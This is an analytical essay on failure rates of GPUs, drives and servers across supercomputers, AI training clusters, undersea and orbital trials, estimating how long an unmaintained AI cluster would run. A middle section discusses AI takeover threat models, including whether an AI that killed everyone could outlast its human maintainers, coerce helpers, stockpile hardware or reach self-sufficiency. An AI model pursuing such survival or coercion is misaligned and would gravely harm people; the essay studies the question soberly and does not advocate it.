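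Some large fleets have avoided waves. Summit, which succeeded Titan at Oak Ridge, ran 27,648 GPUs from 2018 to 2024, and there seems to be no published account of a wave among them. Blue Waters had no wave either, although most of its GPUs came from the same batch as Titan's. Backblaze's *Hard Drive Reliability Review for 2015* describes more than 4,500 HGST drives that averaged almost five years old, of which only 1.55 percent had failed.

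It is tempting to treat Summit's 27,648 GPUs as a very large sample, but for this purpose Summit is a sample of one. Its GPUs shared a design, so a serious defect would probably have affected a large part of the fleet or none of it. If n independent fleets have all avoided a wave, the highest wave probability p that is still consistent with this record, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, satisfies

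(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With one fleet, p is 95 percent, so Summit alone rules out almost nothing. With ten quiet fleets, p is 26 percent. Bringing it below 5 percent would take 59 independent quiet fleets. Titan and Blue Waters, for instance, shared too much hardware to count as two independent trials of the K20X.

A fair estimate of how common these waves are would need a list of fleets chosen before anyone knew how they turned out. Backblaze comes closest, since it publishes results for its good drive models as well as its bad ones. Its two articles describe four models that had been in service for several years by 2015, and one of the four had a wave. If the four were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent. The uncertainty is even greater than that range suggests, because Backblaze wrote one of the articles specifically to explain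 the model that failed.

The rate for a single kind of part would also understate the risk to a cluster. A node contains processors, memory, drives, power supplies, network chips and many small components, and a defect in any one may disable the node. If ten essential kinds of part each had a 3 percent chance of a wave during the cluster's life, the chance of at least one wave would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent.

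The record is also too short to show some defects. HPE's 70,000-hour defect takes eight years to appear, and Summit's record covers only six. Many owners replace their hardware even sooner, so a cluster left to run for ten years would reach an age that few fleets of its kind have reached.

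## How often do failures cluster in data centers and AI clusters?

Studies that log every failure in a fleet are a better guide to clustering than a list of famous defects, because they include the uneventful months. Researchers have found clustering in nearly every fleet they have examined, but most of it is short-lived. For example, a rack goes offline and comes back, a driver bug stops jobs for a few weeks, or one bad GPU produces thousands of errors. Few studies count permanent losses, and few have followed a fleet long enough to observe a wave like Titan's.

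### Disk replacements that came in runs

In 2007, Schroeder and Gibson tested whether disk replacements were independent, using a log of every replacement from August 2001 to May 2006 on a supercomputer with 765 nodes and about 3,400 drives. If drives fail independently at a constant rate, the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution. The machine averaged about ten replacements a month, so fewer than one month in 400 should have had 20 or more, but nearly one in five did. Another fifth of the months had one replacement or none, which should have happened in about three months out of 10,000.

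Months with many replacements also tended to follow one another. The correlation between one month's count and the next was 0.79, while independent failures at a constant rate would give roughly zero. The average number of replacements in a week was nine times as high after a week with many replacements as after a week with few.

Much of this came from slow changes in the failure rate over the machine's life. Within the third year alone, the factor of nine shrank to about two, and the monthly counts for the second and third years were consistent with a Poisson distribution. Drives that wear out at the same pace can still fail independently in the strict sense, but an owner who assumed a constant failure rate would mispredict how many fail in a given period.

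The constant-rate formula is least accurate over short periods. Two drives failed within an hour of each other four times as often as it predicts, and within ten hours twice as often. This matters during rebuilds, when a second drive failure can cause data loss. Suppose the formula predicts one such loss every 100 years for a system with one-hour rebuilds. If the fourfold factor also holds within a single storage group, the true rate is one every 25 years.

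These statistics leave out the largest shared defect in the study, a failing lubricant, because the customer who had 11,000 drives replaced for it did not record them as failures. Schroeder and Gibson did not analyze batches, since customers rarely know which of their drives were made together. They warn that characterizing bad batches may take far more than 100,000 drives.

### Racks at Google and drives at Alibaba

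Later studies covered larger fleets. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues, 2010) followed Google's main storage system, which had tens of clusters with 1,000 to 7,000 servers each, for a year. *Reading*, a blog post by Loughran (2011), picks out the paper's main findings: server failures were not independent, most correlated failures stayed within one rack, and most failures lasted less than 15 minutes. Planned work such as operating system upgrades caused a large share of the outages.

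Even brief rack failures can make an availability estimate far too optimistic. Suppose each server is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, and a tenth of that is due to failures of its whole rack. An engineer who stores copies of a file on three servers and assumes they fail independently would expect all three to be unavailable 0.001³ of the time, or 0.03 seconds a year. If the servers share a rack, the real figure is at least 0.01 percent, or 53 minutes a year, which is 100,000 times the estimate. Putting the copies in different racks removes most of this error, but doesn't protect against a defect that every rack shares.

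In *What Can We Learn from Four Years of Data Center Hardware Failures?*, Wang, Zhang and Xu (2017) studied 290,000 repair tickets from hundreds of thousands of servers between 2012 and 2016. They argue that failures had become more complex as data centers adopted cheaper, less reliable parts and a wider mix of hardware. Assuming at least 200,000 servers, there were at most about 0.36 tickets per server per year. This is an upper limit on how often hardware needed attention, but it is weak evidence of how many servers failed permanently.

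Most of what storage engineers knew about correlated failures was still anecdotal in 2021. A post on the storage blog DSHR (2021) mentions one group of drives at Facebook that failed at a rate of over 60 percent a year, and says there was too little data for building models. The post welcomes a new study of solid-state drives at Alibaba, *An In-Depth Study of Correlated Failures in Production SSD-Based Data Centers* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2021). The study measured, among other things, the share of failures that occurred within a set time of another failure in the same node or rack.

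The charts in that study understate the shares within a month because a programming error applied a limit of 30 hours instead, according to *Corrections to the FAST'21 paper* (2022). The error doesn't affect the findings in the text. Clusters that build up over a month look more like a failure wave than clusters that end within minutes. But this measure, like the comparison of Titan's cabinets, could miss a defect spread evenly across a whole fleet.

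### New AI hardware and its early faults

The newest AI fleets have had plenty of shared faults, and engineers have fixed many of them in software. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) covers ten months in which Meta's fleet of in-house network cards grew 130-fold. Two faults accounted for about 60 percent of repairs: a bug in starting servers over the network, and a poor interaction between the cards and the switches in their racks. Meta fixed each in firmware within six to ten weeks.

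An owner who treated those repairs as random wear would have overestimated later failures, because eliminating the two faults should cut the repair rate to about 40 percent of its earlier level. Forecasts based on early failures can therefore be too high as well as too low, as one based on Titan's first two years would have been. An unmaintained cluster could receive such fixes only while someone was still writing firmware for it.

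Meta has had a similar experience with AMD's MI350X GPUs. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), the rate of training failures has more than halved from its peak, as engineers dealt with memory faults and with silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without crashing. To find the chip responsible, the system runs the same calculation on every GPU in a server and flags the one whose result differs from all the others. This works well for an isolated bad chip, but it would miss a design flaw that made every GPU give the same wrong answer.

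Lockwood (2026), who helped support the training of a very large model at Microsoft, explains in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* why new fleets have so much trouble. He writes that such projects used some of the first GPUs off the production line, along with new processors, network cards and packaging. Rare faults that had escaped testing appeared once training began at scale, often with error messages that nobody had seen before, and specialists had to watch the machines around the clock. It would be better to get a cluster through this period before leaving it without maintenance.

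The causes of failure change over time within one company and differ between operators, so a list of likely failures from one fleet is a weak guide to another's. Faulty GPU computation was once the leading cause of interruptions in the Meta training job that Salpekar and colleagues describe. In their latest figures it had fallen to fourth, at 7.4 percent, while faults in devices attached to the servers' internal data bus had risen from negligible to 18 percent. Lablup found that errors in NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, were the most common kind in its cluster, at 29.4 percent. Memory errors were the most common, at 38.9 percent, in the data for another fault-detection system, Minder.

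Google's AI chips, called TPUs, depend on ordinary computers that host them, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) names these hosts as the main challenge to availability. An Ironwood supercomputer has 2,304 hosts, each with four TPUs. If each host works 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the rest, all 2,304 work at once only 10 percent of the time. Google therefore joins blocks of 64 chips through optical switches, which can route around a failure. Each block needs only 16 hosts, so on average about 142 of the 144 blocks would be working. This design works well against scattered failures, but a fault common to all the hosts would affect every block.

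### Changing failure rates at Meta's research clusters

Kokolis and colleagues provide the best public record of how an AI cluster's failure rate changes over time. On RSC-1, the rate over 30-day periods ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, more variation than chance alone could produce. RSC-1 has about 2,000 nodes, so its average rate of 6.5 would mean about 390 failures in a typical 30-day period. If failures were independent and the rate constant, 95 percent of such periods would have between about 350 and 430 failures. The actual rates correspond to about 150 failures in the best periods and 1,050 in the worst.

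Some of the variation came from better measurement. Each time Meta added a health check, the failure rate appeared to rise because the check exposed problems that had probably already existed. The main episodes, a driver bug and a run of bad network links on a few nodes, were real but temporary.

Kokolis and colleagues also report that 3 percent of hardware failures on RSC-1, and 5 percent on its sister cluster RSC-2, coincided with another event of similar priority. Their examples are mostly several symptoms of one fault, so these figures don't directly measure correlation between machines. On RSC-1, 43 percent of data bus errors coincided with an off-the-bus error, as expected when both are signs of losing the same GPU.

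Comparing failure rates across job sizes is a better test of whether nodes fail together. A job on 128 nodes should fail 128 times as often as a job on one node if nodes fail independently, and less often if failures usually hit many nodes at once, since a single event would then account for many node failures. Lockwood made this comparison in his notes on the Meta study. Jobs on one node ran for 47.7 days between failures, and jobs on 128 nodes ran for 7.9 hours, equivalent to 42.1 days per node. He concludes that a cluster is close to a set of independent nodes in series, where any one failure stops the job.

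In the same study, jobs on about 4,000 GPUs went around 10 hours between failures, whereas extrapolating from the 128-node jobs would give two hours. Repeated failures may have lowered the 128-node figure, since one job of that size hit a node failure and then restarted 35 times.

Even a perfect fit would not rule out a failure wave. If a shared defect tripled the hazard rate of every node, jobs of every size would fail three times as often, and the ratio of large-job to small-job failure rates would stay the same. Lockwood's model is good for deciding how often a job should save its progress this month, but it doesn't predict the failure rate in three years.

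The two Meta clusters had the same basic design and the same model of GPU, NVIDIA's A100, but RSC-1 had 2.8 times as many failures per node-day as RSC-2, and technicians swapped its GPUs about three times as often. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that RSC-1's workload was harder on the hardware. Lockwood finds this unconvincing and asks whether RSC-1 had been in service longer. Whatever the cause, using one cluster's failure rate to predict the other's would have given an answer wrong by a factor of almost three.

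Meta also looked for "lemon" nodes that kept turning up in failed jobs. Kokolis and colleagues credit this with cutting the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14 to 4 percent. Lockwood agrees that finding such nodes is useful, but suspects that the group chose its definition of a large job to make the result look better. But *AIReSim* (2026), which describes a simulator for AI clusters, points out that removing servers too freely leaves a job short of the minimum number it needs, such as 4,096. In an unmaintained cluster, a server removed by mistake might never come back, unless software could test it.

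### Thousands of errors, six replaced GPUs

The clearest demonstration that error counts say little about permanent losses comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, compared its A100 GPUs with the newer H100s and reported how many of each the operators had replaced:

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
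| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Errors per replaced GPU | About 3,700 | About 900 |
| Share replaced per year | 0.36% | 0.82% |

A "critical" error here is one that can interrupt a job and may need an engineer's attention. Nearly all of these errors left the GPU usable after a reset or reboot. The H100s' higher replacement rate could easily be due to chance, because two replacements in 146 days are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 3 percent a year.

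One bad GPU can distort the statistics of an entire fleet. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, also analyzed Delta's test period and counted 38,905 memory errors that the GPUs failed to contain, 61 percent of all errors. Four GPUs produced them, and one of the four produced 99 percent. One burst lasted 17 days in May 2022 because no monitoring system prompted anyone to reset the GPU. Memory looks like the least reliable part of the machine when these errors are included, but they found it over 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware when they excluded them.

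Other errors spread between GPUs, but only within a node. Of the 1,922 NVLink errors on the A100s during normal operation, 42 percent affected two or more GPUs. Delta's engineers regarded most NVLink errors as harmless, although about half of those that hit a running job caused it to fail. If a permanent fault spread the same way, a cluster would lose whole nodes rather than single GPUs, which is a good reason to forecast survival by node.

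The system processor, a small helper chip that manages the GPU, caused trouble for several owners of A100s. Delta recorded 3,857 errors from it on A100s and only three on H100s, which Cui and colleagues attribute partly to new drivers. Amazon recommends disabling it to make GPUs more stable. At Meta, Kokolis and colleagues traced timeouts in the same processor to a driver bug, which a patch fixed. Separate companies can therefore have the same fault at about the same time, and exchanging information with another owner of the same GPU may be as useful as monitoring one's own.

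Memory is the more worrying part of the H100. An H100 on Delta had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100, mainly because it has 2.4 times as much memory. Both models can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare, but each has at most 512 spare rows, and the H100 has no more than the A100 despite its larger memory. In an unmaintained cluster, nobody can replenish these spares. Eight attempts to replace a row had already failed on the H100s within 146 days, while none had failed on the A100s in 895 days. The whole H100 fleet had only 24 uncorrectable errors, so the failed replacements most likely came from a few GPUs with bad sections of memory. It is far too early to tell whether ordinary H100s will run out of spares.

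Some of these traits come from the GPU model and some from the site, and a study of one AI cluster can't separate the two. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) pools data on 10,693 GPUs of the A100's generation from Delta and two other supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter. The paper justifies pooling by arguing that GPUs of one generation share reliability traits, while each site's settings and workload can bias the results. Titan and Blue Waters show how much sites can differ.

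*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes *Falcon*, a system that searches GPUs' routine measurements for warning signs that might let an operator act before a GPU fails. Falcon treats different kinds of fault separately, which seems wise. On Delta, 99 percent of errors in the A100's system processor came without any earlier error, so an operator could not have predicted them from an error log alone.

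### Power swings that wear out a whole site

A GPU error log can also omit damage to the equipment the GPUs depend on. Training makes every GPU in a cluster start and stop calculating in unison, so the site's demand for power rises and falls with them. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Fortune in August, draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts. One says half of a gigawatt site's demand can appear and disappear every few seconds. Another says demand sometimes jumps to 50 percent above the site's design level.

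Most power equipment can't withstand these swings for long. Batteries installed to smooth them have sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks. Cranks have broken off gas engines, and turbines have cracked at data centers in the UK. One person told Malik that gas turbines had also cracked at Colossus, xAI's computing site in Memphis. The site's parent company did not respond to questions. Cooling systems are wearing out early too. Worn equipment can also let current jump between conductors, which puts the chips at some risk of damage.

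Malik gives no count of affected sites, and several of the experts sell products that smooth out power. The claim that some sites run only about 80 percent of the time comes from one unnamed person involved in financing them. But the accounts of physical damage come from many people in several countries, and the mechanism is simple. All the battery banks on a site absorb the same power swings, so they should wear out at around the same time.

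For a cluster without maintenance, this could matter sooner than any defect in the GPUs. Batteries that last for months would wear out long before resistors like Titan's began to fail, and the turbines and cooling pumps would then be under more strain. Operators can reduce the swings by having idle GPUs do dummy calculations, though this wastes electricity. A cluster that answered many unrelated requests, instead of training one model, would probably have smaller swings because its GPUs would not work in step.

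Reliability studies of AI clusters hardly mention any of this. Salpekar and colleagues' list of interruptions has no entry for the site's power supply. Delta had eight full-system outages in 855 days. None came from a GPU error, and one came from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

### Too young to show a wave

Most AI fleets with published records are either younger than Titan was when its trouble began or have records too short to show a trend. Meta's data covers 11 months for its research clusters and ten months for network cards, and Delta's data on H100s covers less than five months. Companies also tend to move their largest jobs to new hardware, where early faults dominate the statistics.

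Delta's A100s have the longest record of the AI GPUs in these studies, and it looks reassuring. Errors were ten times as frequent during testing as afterward, and Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in the hazard rate over 895 days of normal operation. Only 0.36 percent of the GPUs needed replacing each year.

Titan looked just as reliable at that age. Its failure rate in the first two years was 0.28 percent a year, even counting transient errors. A study of Titan covering the first 895 days of full service would have ended in November 2015, five months before the laboratory understood how large the problem was. An estimated 1 to 2 percent of Titan's original GPUs failed within two and a half years. At that rate, a fleet of 448 GPUs with the same defect would have lost between four and nine, and Delta's operators replaced four.

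## How do people estimate how long an unmaintained cluster would run?

Nobody has left a large AI cluster running for years without repairs, so every estimate of how long one would last is extrapolated from other machines. People usually take the failure rate of a maintained cluster, assume that GPUs fail independently at that constant rate, and calculate when half of them would be dead. With the best-known data, from Meta's training of Llama 3, this gives about eight years. Other data give anything from four years to nearly two centuries, mostly because the sources count different things as failures.

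### Could an AI outlast the people who maintain it?

The question comes up in debates about whether an AI could kill everyone and survive. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied in a blog post that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants, replace broken parts and make the replacements. The post estimates that GPUs last five to seven years. Making new ones requires a supply chain with only a few key companies at each step, and much of the knowledge is only in engineers' heads.

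The post considers several objections:

- An AI might work out how to do all of this itself. But it couldn't be confident without practicing, and people would notice an AI practicing chip manufacturing far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.
- It might coerce or persuade the people it needs. But they are spread around the world, and it would need all of them to cooperate.
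- It might not care about its own survival. But an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could still destroy itself along with humanity.

One reader commented that the post overstates these problems because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's side. The reader agrees that the AI would need people for some time, and thinks the interesting question is how long. Other critics point out that the AI would inherit the world's existing hardware, including new chips still in warehouses. It could also stockpile energy or build its own facilities in advance. It might then need no new GPUs for years, as long as the existing ones lasted until robots could make more.

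The AI would have to become self-sufficient in that time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. The definition covers the chips, the power plants and factories that supply them, and the robots that would maintain everything. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

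The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks self-sufficient AI will take much longer. He puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. In their debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra disagree mainly about robots and unwritten knowledge.

Cotra thinks limited intelligence holds robots back more than their bodies do, and that AI progress will fix this. Lee is more worried about hands and durability. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't economical, while a human body can work for decades. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on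 the industry's unwritten knowledge because it would be profitable, and expects more capable systems to learn the rest by trial and error.

If Lee is right about the factories, hardware lifetimes matter a great deal. If restarting chip production took 20 years and GPUs failed at 9 percent a year, only 17 percent of today's GPUs would still be working when the first new ones arrived. That might be enough because, as Cotra points out, AI systems could fit more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient. However, she expects these gains to run out eventually.

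A cluster with no maintenance is the extreme case. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she wants someone to track how that number changes. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could rely on a small group of coerced or willing helpers, who could replace GPUs for as long as they had spares.

### Data centers that technicians can't reach

Engineers ask a similar question about data centers in orbit. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that Google announced a project in November 2025, SpaceX has applied to operate up to a million data center satellites, and China has launched 12 satellites of a computing constellation. NVIDIA and SpaceX plan to launch a 72-GPU system in 2027, according to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026).

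Some companies intend to treat data center satellites as disposable, since AI chips become obsolete in three to five years. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thinks this would waste working solar panels and radiators, and would have robots replace the computing modules instead (Tomaswick, 2026, *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers*). A 1-megawatt cluster would need about 400 replacements a year, and a 1-gigawatt cluster would need about 400,000, with up to 25 metric tons of parts delivered each day.

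These figures show how much maintenance a designer expects, but they aren't failure rates. A megawatt is enough for 200 of Turyshev's 5-kilowatt computing modules. Upgrading each one every three to five years would account for only 40 to 67 of the 400 replacements a year. The rest would have to be repairs or replacements of other parts, such as batteries and pumps, but Tomaswick doesn't give a breakdown.

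Designers of disposable satellites want to know how much computing they will get over about five years, while people who worry about AI takeover want to know when too little would be left for the AI to continue. Both can use the same survival curve, but the second group's estimate depends much more on what happens after year five, for which there is much less data.

### The Llama 3 calculation

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72. Dividing by the total running time gives a yearly rate:

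(148 + 72) / (16,384 × 54/365) = 220 / 2,424 = 0.09 per GPU per year

The counts are a better basis for an estimate than the percentages printed beside them. The paper lists 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent of the 419 interruptions, but 148 is 35.3 percent of 419. The percentage is probably the mistake, because the counts add up to exactly 419 while the percentages add up to only 95. Working backward from 30.1 percent would give 126 faulty GPUs and a rate of 8 percent.

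To turn this rate into a lifetime, the usual estimate treats it as a constant hazard, so that the share of GPUs still working after t years is exp(−0.09t). Half of the fleet is left when

t = ln 2 / λ = 0.693 / 0.09 = 7.7 years

The answer changes a lot with the share of GPUs that the owner needs:

| Share of GPUs still working | Age of the cluster |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 years |
| 75% | 3.2 years |
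| 50% | 7.7 years |
| 25% | 15.4 years |
| 10% | 25.6 years |

The bottom rows are hard to believe because they ignore wear-out, but they show why the threshold matters. Under the formula, an AI that could run on a tenth of its original hardware would last more than three times as long as one that needed half.

### Why the estimate looks so precise

If GPUs fail independently, the number of survivors in a large fleet can be predicted closely. If each of 100,000 GPUs has a 50 percent chance of still working after 7.7 years, an average of 50,000 survive, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 158. The fleet is then losing 4,500 GPUs a year, or 12.3 a day, so a difference of 158 GPUs moves the date when half have failed by only 158/12.3, or about 13 days.

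The standard deviation of the halfway date is 1/(λ√N) for a fleet of N GPUs. For a satellite with 72 GPUs it is 1.3 years, so one small cluster could last much longer or shorter than another of the same size. In a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, this random variation nearly disappears.

The 13-day figure assumes that the owner knows λ exactly. Meta's count of 220 interruptions has a statistical error of about 7 percent, which moves the halfway date by about six months. The uncertainty over how many of those interruptions involved a GPU that was really dead is much larger.

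### An interruption is not a dead GPU

The same GPU can interrupt a job several times, and many faults disappear after a reset. Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work after only three of the interruptions; software handled the rest. More than three GPUs may have died, because software can replace a dead server with a spare and leave the repair for later.

The count can also be too low. It leaves out GPUs that died while they weren't part of the job, and a failed GPU may put others out of use. The possible range is wide. If only one in ten of the 220 interruptions had permanently disabled a GPU, the hazard would be 0.9 percent a year, and half of the fleet would still work after 77 years. If every interruption had permanently disabled a whole server with eight GPUs, the hazard would be 73 percent a year, and half of the fleet would be out of use in just under a year.

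Neither extreme is likely, but the second shows how much the estimate depends on whether software can keep using a server after one of its GPUs fails.

Meta's newer figures suggest a lower rate. In the later job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 155 interruptions to GPU memory and 50 to faulty GPU computation. If each server had eight GPUs, the rate for these two causes was 3.2 percent a year, about a third of the Llama 3 rate:

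| Cause | Llama 3 | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| GPU memory | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Total | 9.1% | 3.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in interruptions from faulty GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues credit fixes for specific kinds of failure and quicker removal of faulty GPUs. An unmaintained cluster would benefit from the fixes. But removing a bad GPU improves Meta's statistics only because a good one replaces it, while an unmaintained cluster would be left one GPU smaller. Its loss rate could therefore be higher than 3.2 percent, even though some of the interruptions did no lasting damage.

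### "Three years at most"

A much shorter estimate has circulated widely since 2024. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov of Tom's Hardware reported that heavily used GPUs typically last one to two years, and three at most. The claim came from an unnamed AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and an investor posted it on social media. Shilov could not verify the source but found the claim plausible because a modern data center GPU gives off at least 700 watts of heat.

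In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the quotation to what looks like an interview for a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. He argues that these interviews reward sounding confident, and that someone who knew Google's failure rates would probably have given them.

Shilov's article contains some evidence against the claim. He calculates an annual failure rate of 9 percent from the Llama 3 data and multiplies it by three to get 27 percent after three years. A constant hazard gives 24 percent, because a GPU that has died can't fail again. If the typical GPU lasted 18 months and the hazard were constant, about 1,100 of Meta's GPUs would have died in 54 days, five times the number of interruptions that Meta attributed to GPUs and their memory. This doesn't rule out GPUs that work well for a year or two and then wear out quickly, and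 Shilov suspects that failures increase after the first year.

Goedecke's evidence from older hardware addresses this better. Google has said that it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilization. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which NVIDIA began making in 2020. An anonymous commenter described a university cluster that lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, which corresponds to a hazard of at most 3.7 percent a year. Goedecke also cites Titan's survival curves. He says the study behind them tries to account for GPUs that technicians replaced early, but that he hasn't looked into how.

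These examples are good evidence that three years is not a hard limit. They are weaker evidence about an unmaintained cluster, because people maintained all of these machines. Amazon can use a server for six years by replacing the GPUs inside it. Google's statement shows that some chips have lasted eight years, but not what share of the original fleet has lasted that long.

Some of the disagreement is about economics. A GPU may be worth replacing after three years because a newer one does more work for the same electricity. Goedecke gives the example of the B100, which reportedly uses twice the power of an A100 but does five times as much work. An AI with no access to new chips would keep the old ones running.

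AI Impacts gives GPUs a life of five to seven years, which could mean two things. If it is the average life under a constant failure rate, half of the GPUs would fail within 3.5 to 4.9 years. If it is the age at which GPUs wear out, nearly all would last five years and very few more than seven.

### Epoch AI's rate and Turyshev's model

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, used the Llama 3 data to examine whether hardware failures would limit the size of training runs. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* counts all 419 interruptions, including those caused by software bugs, and gets one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or 17.5 percent per GPU per year. Counting every interruption is reasonable for this purpose, since any interruption stops a training job, but the resulting rate would be far too high as an estimate of permanent losses.

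Epoch AI concludes that failures won't be a serious obstacle even for clusters of a million GPUs, but its reasoning depends on failed nodes being replaced. It assumes that such a cluster has 20 node failures an hour and that replacing a node takes a day, so 480 spare nodes are enough. If nobody restocked the spares, and no failed node recovered after a reset, they would run out in 24 hours.

The analysis also assumes that failures are independent. For instance, Epoch AI calculates that a training run is about 4 million times less likely to lose its data if three groups of GPUs hold copies instead of two. That figure would be far too optimistic if one event could disable all three groups. Epoch AI excludes power cuts, fires and other disasters from the calculation and recommends remote backups to protect against them.

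Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, comes closest to modeling a cluster without maintenance. He assumes that no crew repairs the satellites, and he uses the same exponential formula for the share of satellites that survive. The hazard rate is a sum of roughly independent hazards:

λ = radiation + debris + propulsion + software + operations

He gives results for hazards of 0.10 and 0.20 a year over a five-year mission. At the end, 61 percent of the satellites still work under the lower hazard and 37 percent under the higher. Since the satellites that fail work for part of the mission, the owner gets 79 or 63 percent of the computing they would all have provided without failures. Each unit of computing therefore costs 27 or 58 percent more.

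Obsolescence can cost more than failures. If chips on Earth improve by 20 percent a year, the extra cost at the lower hazard rises from 27 to 93 percent. This helps explain why companies might accept disposable satellites and why orbital designs may never provide much evidence of how long hardware could last.

Turyshev's rates are examples rather than measurements. His correction for events that disable many satellites at once only raises the constant hazard rate.

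Applying the same formula to all of these rates, and to the GPU replacements on Delta, gives very different lifetimes:

| Basis of the rate | Rate per year | Half left after |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital satellites, assumed | 10–20% | 3.5–6.9 years |
| Llama 3, all interruptions | 17.5% | 4.0 years |
| Llama 3, GPUs and their memory | 9% | 7.7 years |
| Meta's later job, same two causes | 3.2% | 22 years |
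| A100s replaced on Delta | 0.36% | 190 years |

Delta's rate is the only one based on GPUs that were replaced, but it gives the least believable lifetime. Delta's A100s had been in normal service for less than two and a half years, too short to show when they will wear out.

### Two years on the seabed

The largest trial without maintenance was Microsoft's Project Natick. In June 2018, the company lowered a sealed steel vessel full of servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, where nobody could reach them until it retrieved the vessel in July 2020. TechRadar reported that six of the 855 servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a group on land. Microsoft gives the number of servers in the vessel as 864, which barely changes the failure rate. Both groups used the same hardware, according to heise online's *Microsoft no longer sinks servers in the sea*.

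Over the 25 months, about 0.3 percent of the servers under the sea failed per year, compared with 2.9 percent on land. The rate on land was eight times higher, but with only 14 failures in total, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 30. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so sealing the servers away clearly didn't harm them and probably helped.

It is less clear why Natick's failure rate was low. Microsoft filled the vessel with dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and nobody was inside to bump the equipment. Microsoft also names humidity and temperature changes as causes of failure on land. An abandoned cluster on land would have nobody to bump it, but it would still sit in ordinary air. If the nitrogen made most of the difference, Natick's low failure rate wouldn't apply to it.

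Natick is also weak evidence about GPUs in AI clusters. The vessel used 240 kilowatts, or about 280 watts per server, while a single modern GPU can use 700 watts. Microsoft designed the vessel to run for up to five years without maintenance but retrieved it after two, around the age at which Titan's GPUs were beginning to fail more often.

The project met its commercial goal. Ben Cutler, who led it, had calculated how many servers it could lose and still match a data center on land. In a Microsoft post quoted by Fortune (2020), he said the results were considerably better than that. Microsoft has nevertheless stopped building undersea data centers. The head of its cloud operations said the project had worked and the company would use the lessons elsewhere.

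### Servers in orbit

Trials in space have been much smaller. *Supercomputing in Space* (Smith, 2019) reports that HPE's Spaceborne Computer, a pair of ordinary servers, spent 615 days aboard the International Space Station before returning in June 2019. HPE's Eng Lim Goh told The Register that nine of its 20 solid-state drives and one of its four power supplies failed. The computer kept working because it had spare drives and power supplies already installed.

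Some of the failed drives worked again after a reboot, so Goh suspected their controllers rather than their memory. The software also retired sections of the computer's memory that had produced too many correctable errors, which an unmaintained cluster could do too. But the trial did involve some maintenance, since The Register mentions that NASA's power shutdowns allowed a quick replacement of the power supply.

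It is unclear whether being in space caused the failures. HPE ran an identical computer on Earth for comparison and planned to examine the failed parts. The project's leader told Data Center Dynamics that the examination was never completed because the pandemic closed or restricted HPE's suppliers. He could say only that memory errors were more common in space and that the system had caught all of them.

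HPE later sent up a second computer, which included a GPU. It returned to the station in January 2024 with over 130 terabytes of new storage and updated software (HPE, 2024). Because of this refresh, its years of service are not one long test without maintenance.

The first powerful AI GPU in orbit was an NVIDIA H100 on Starcloud-1, a satellite launched in November 2025. It trained a small language model, but another GPU, an A6000, failed during launch, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres*. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a single GPU has a 91 percent chance of surviving its first year, so one working H100 is almost no evidence of how often GPUs fail in orbit.

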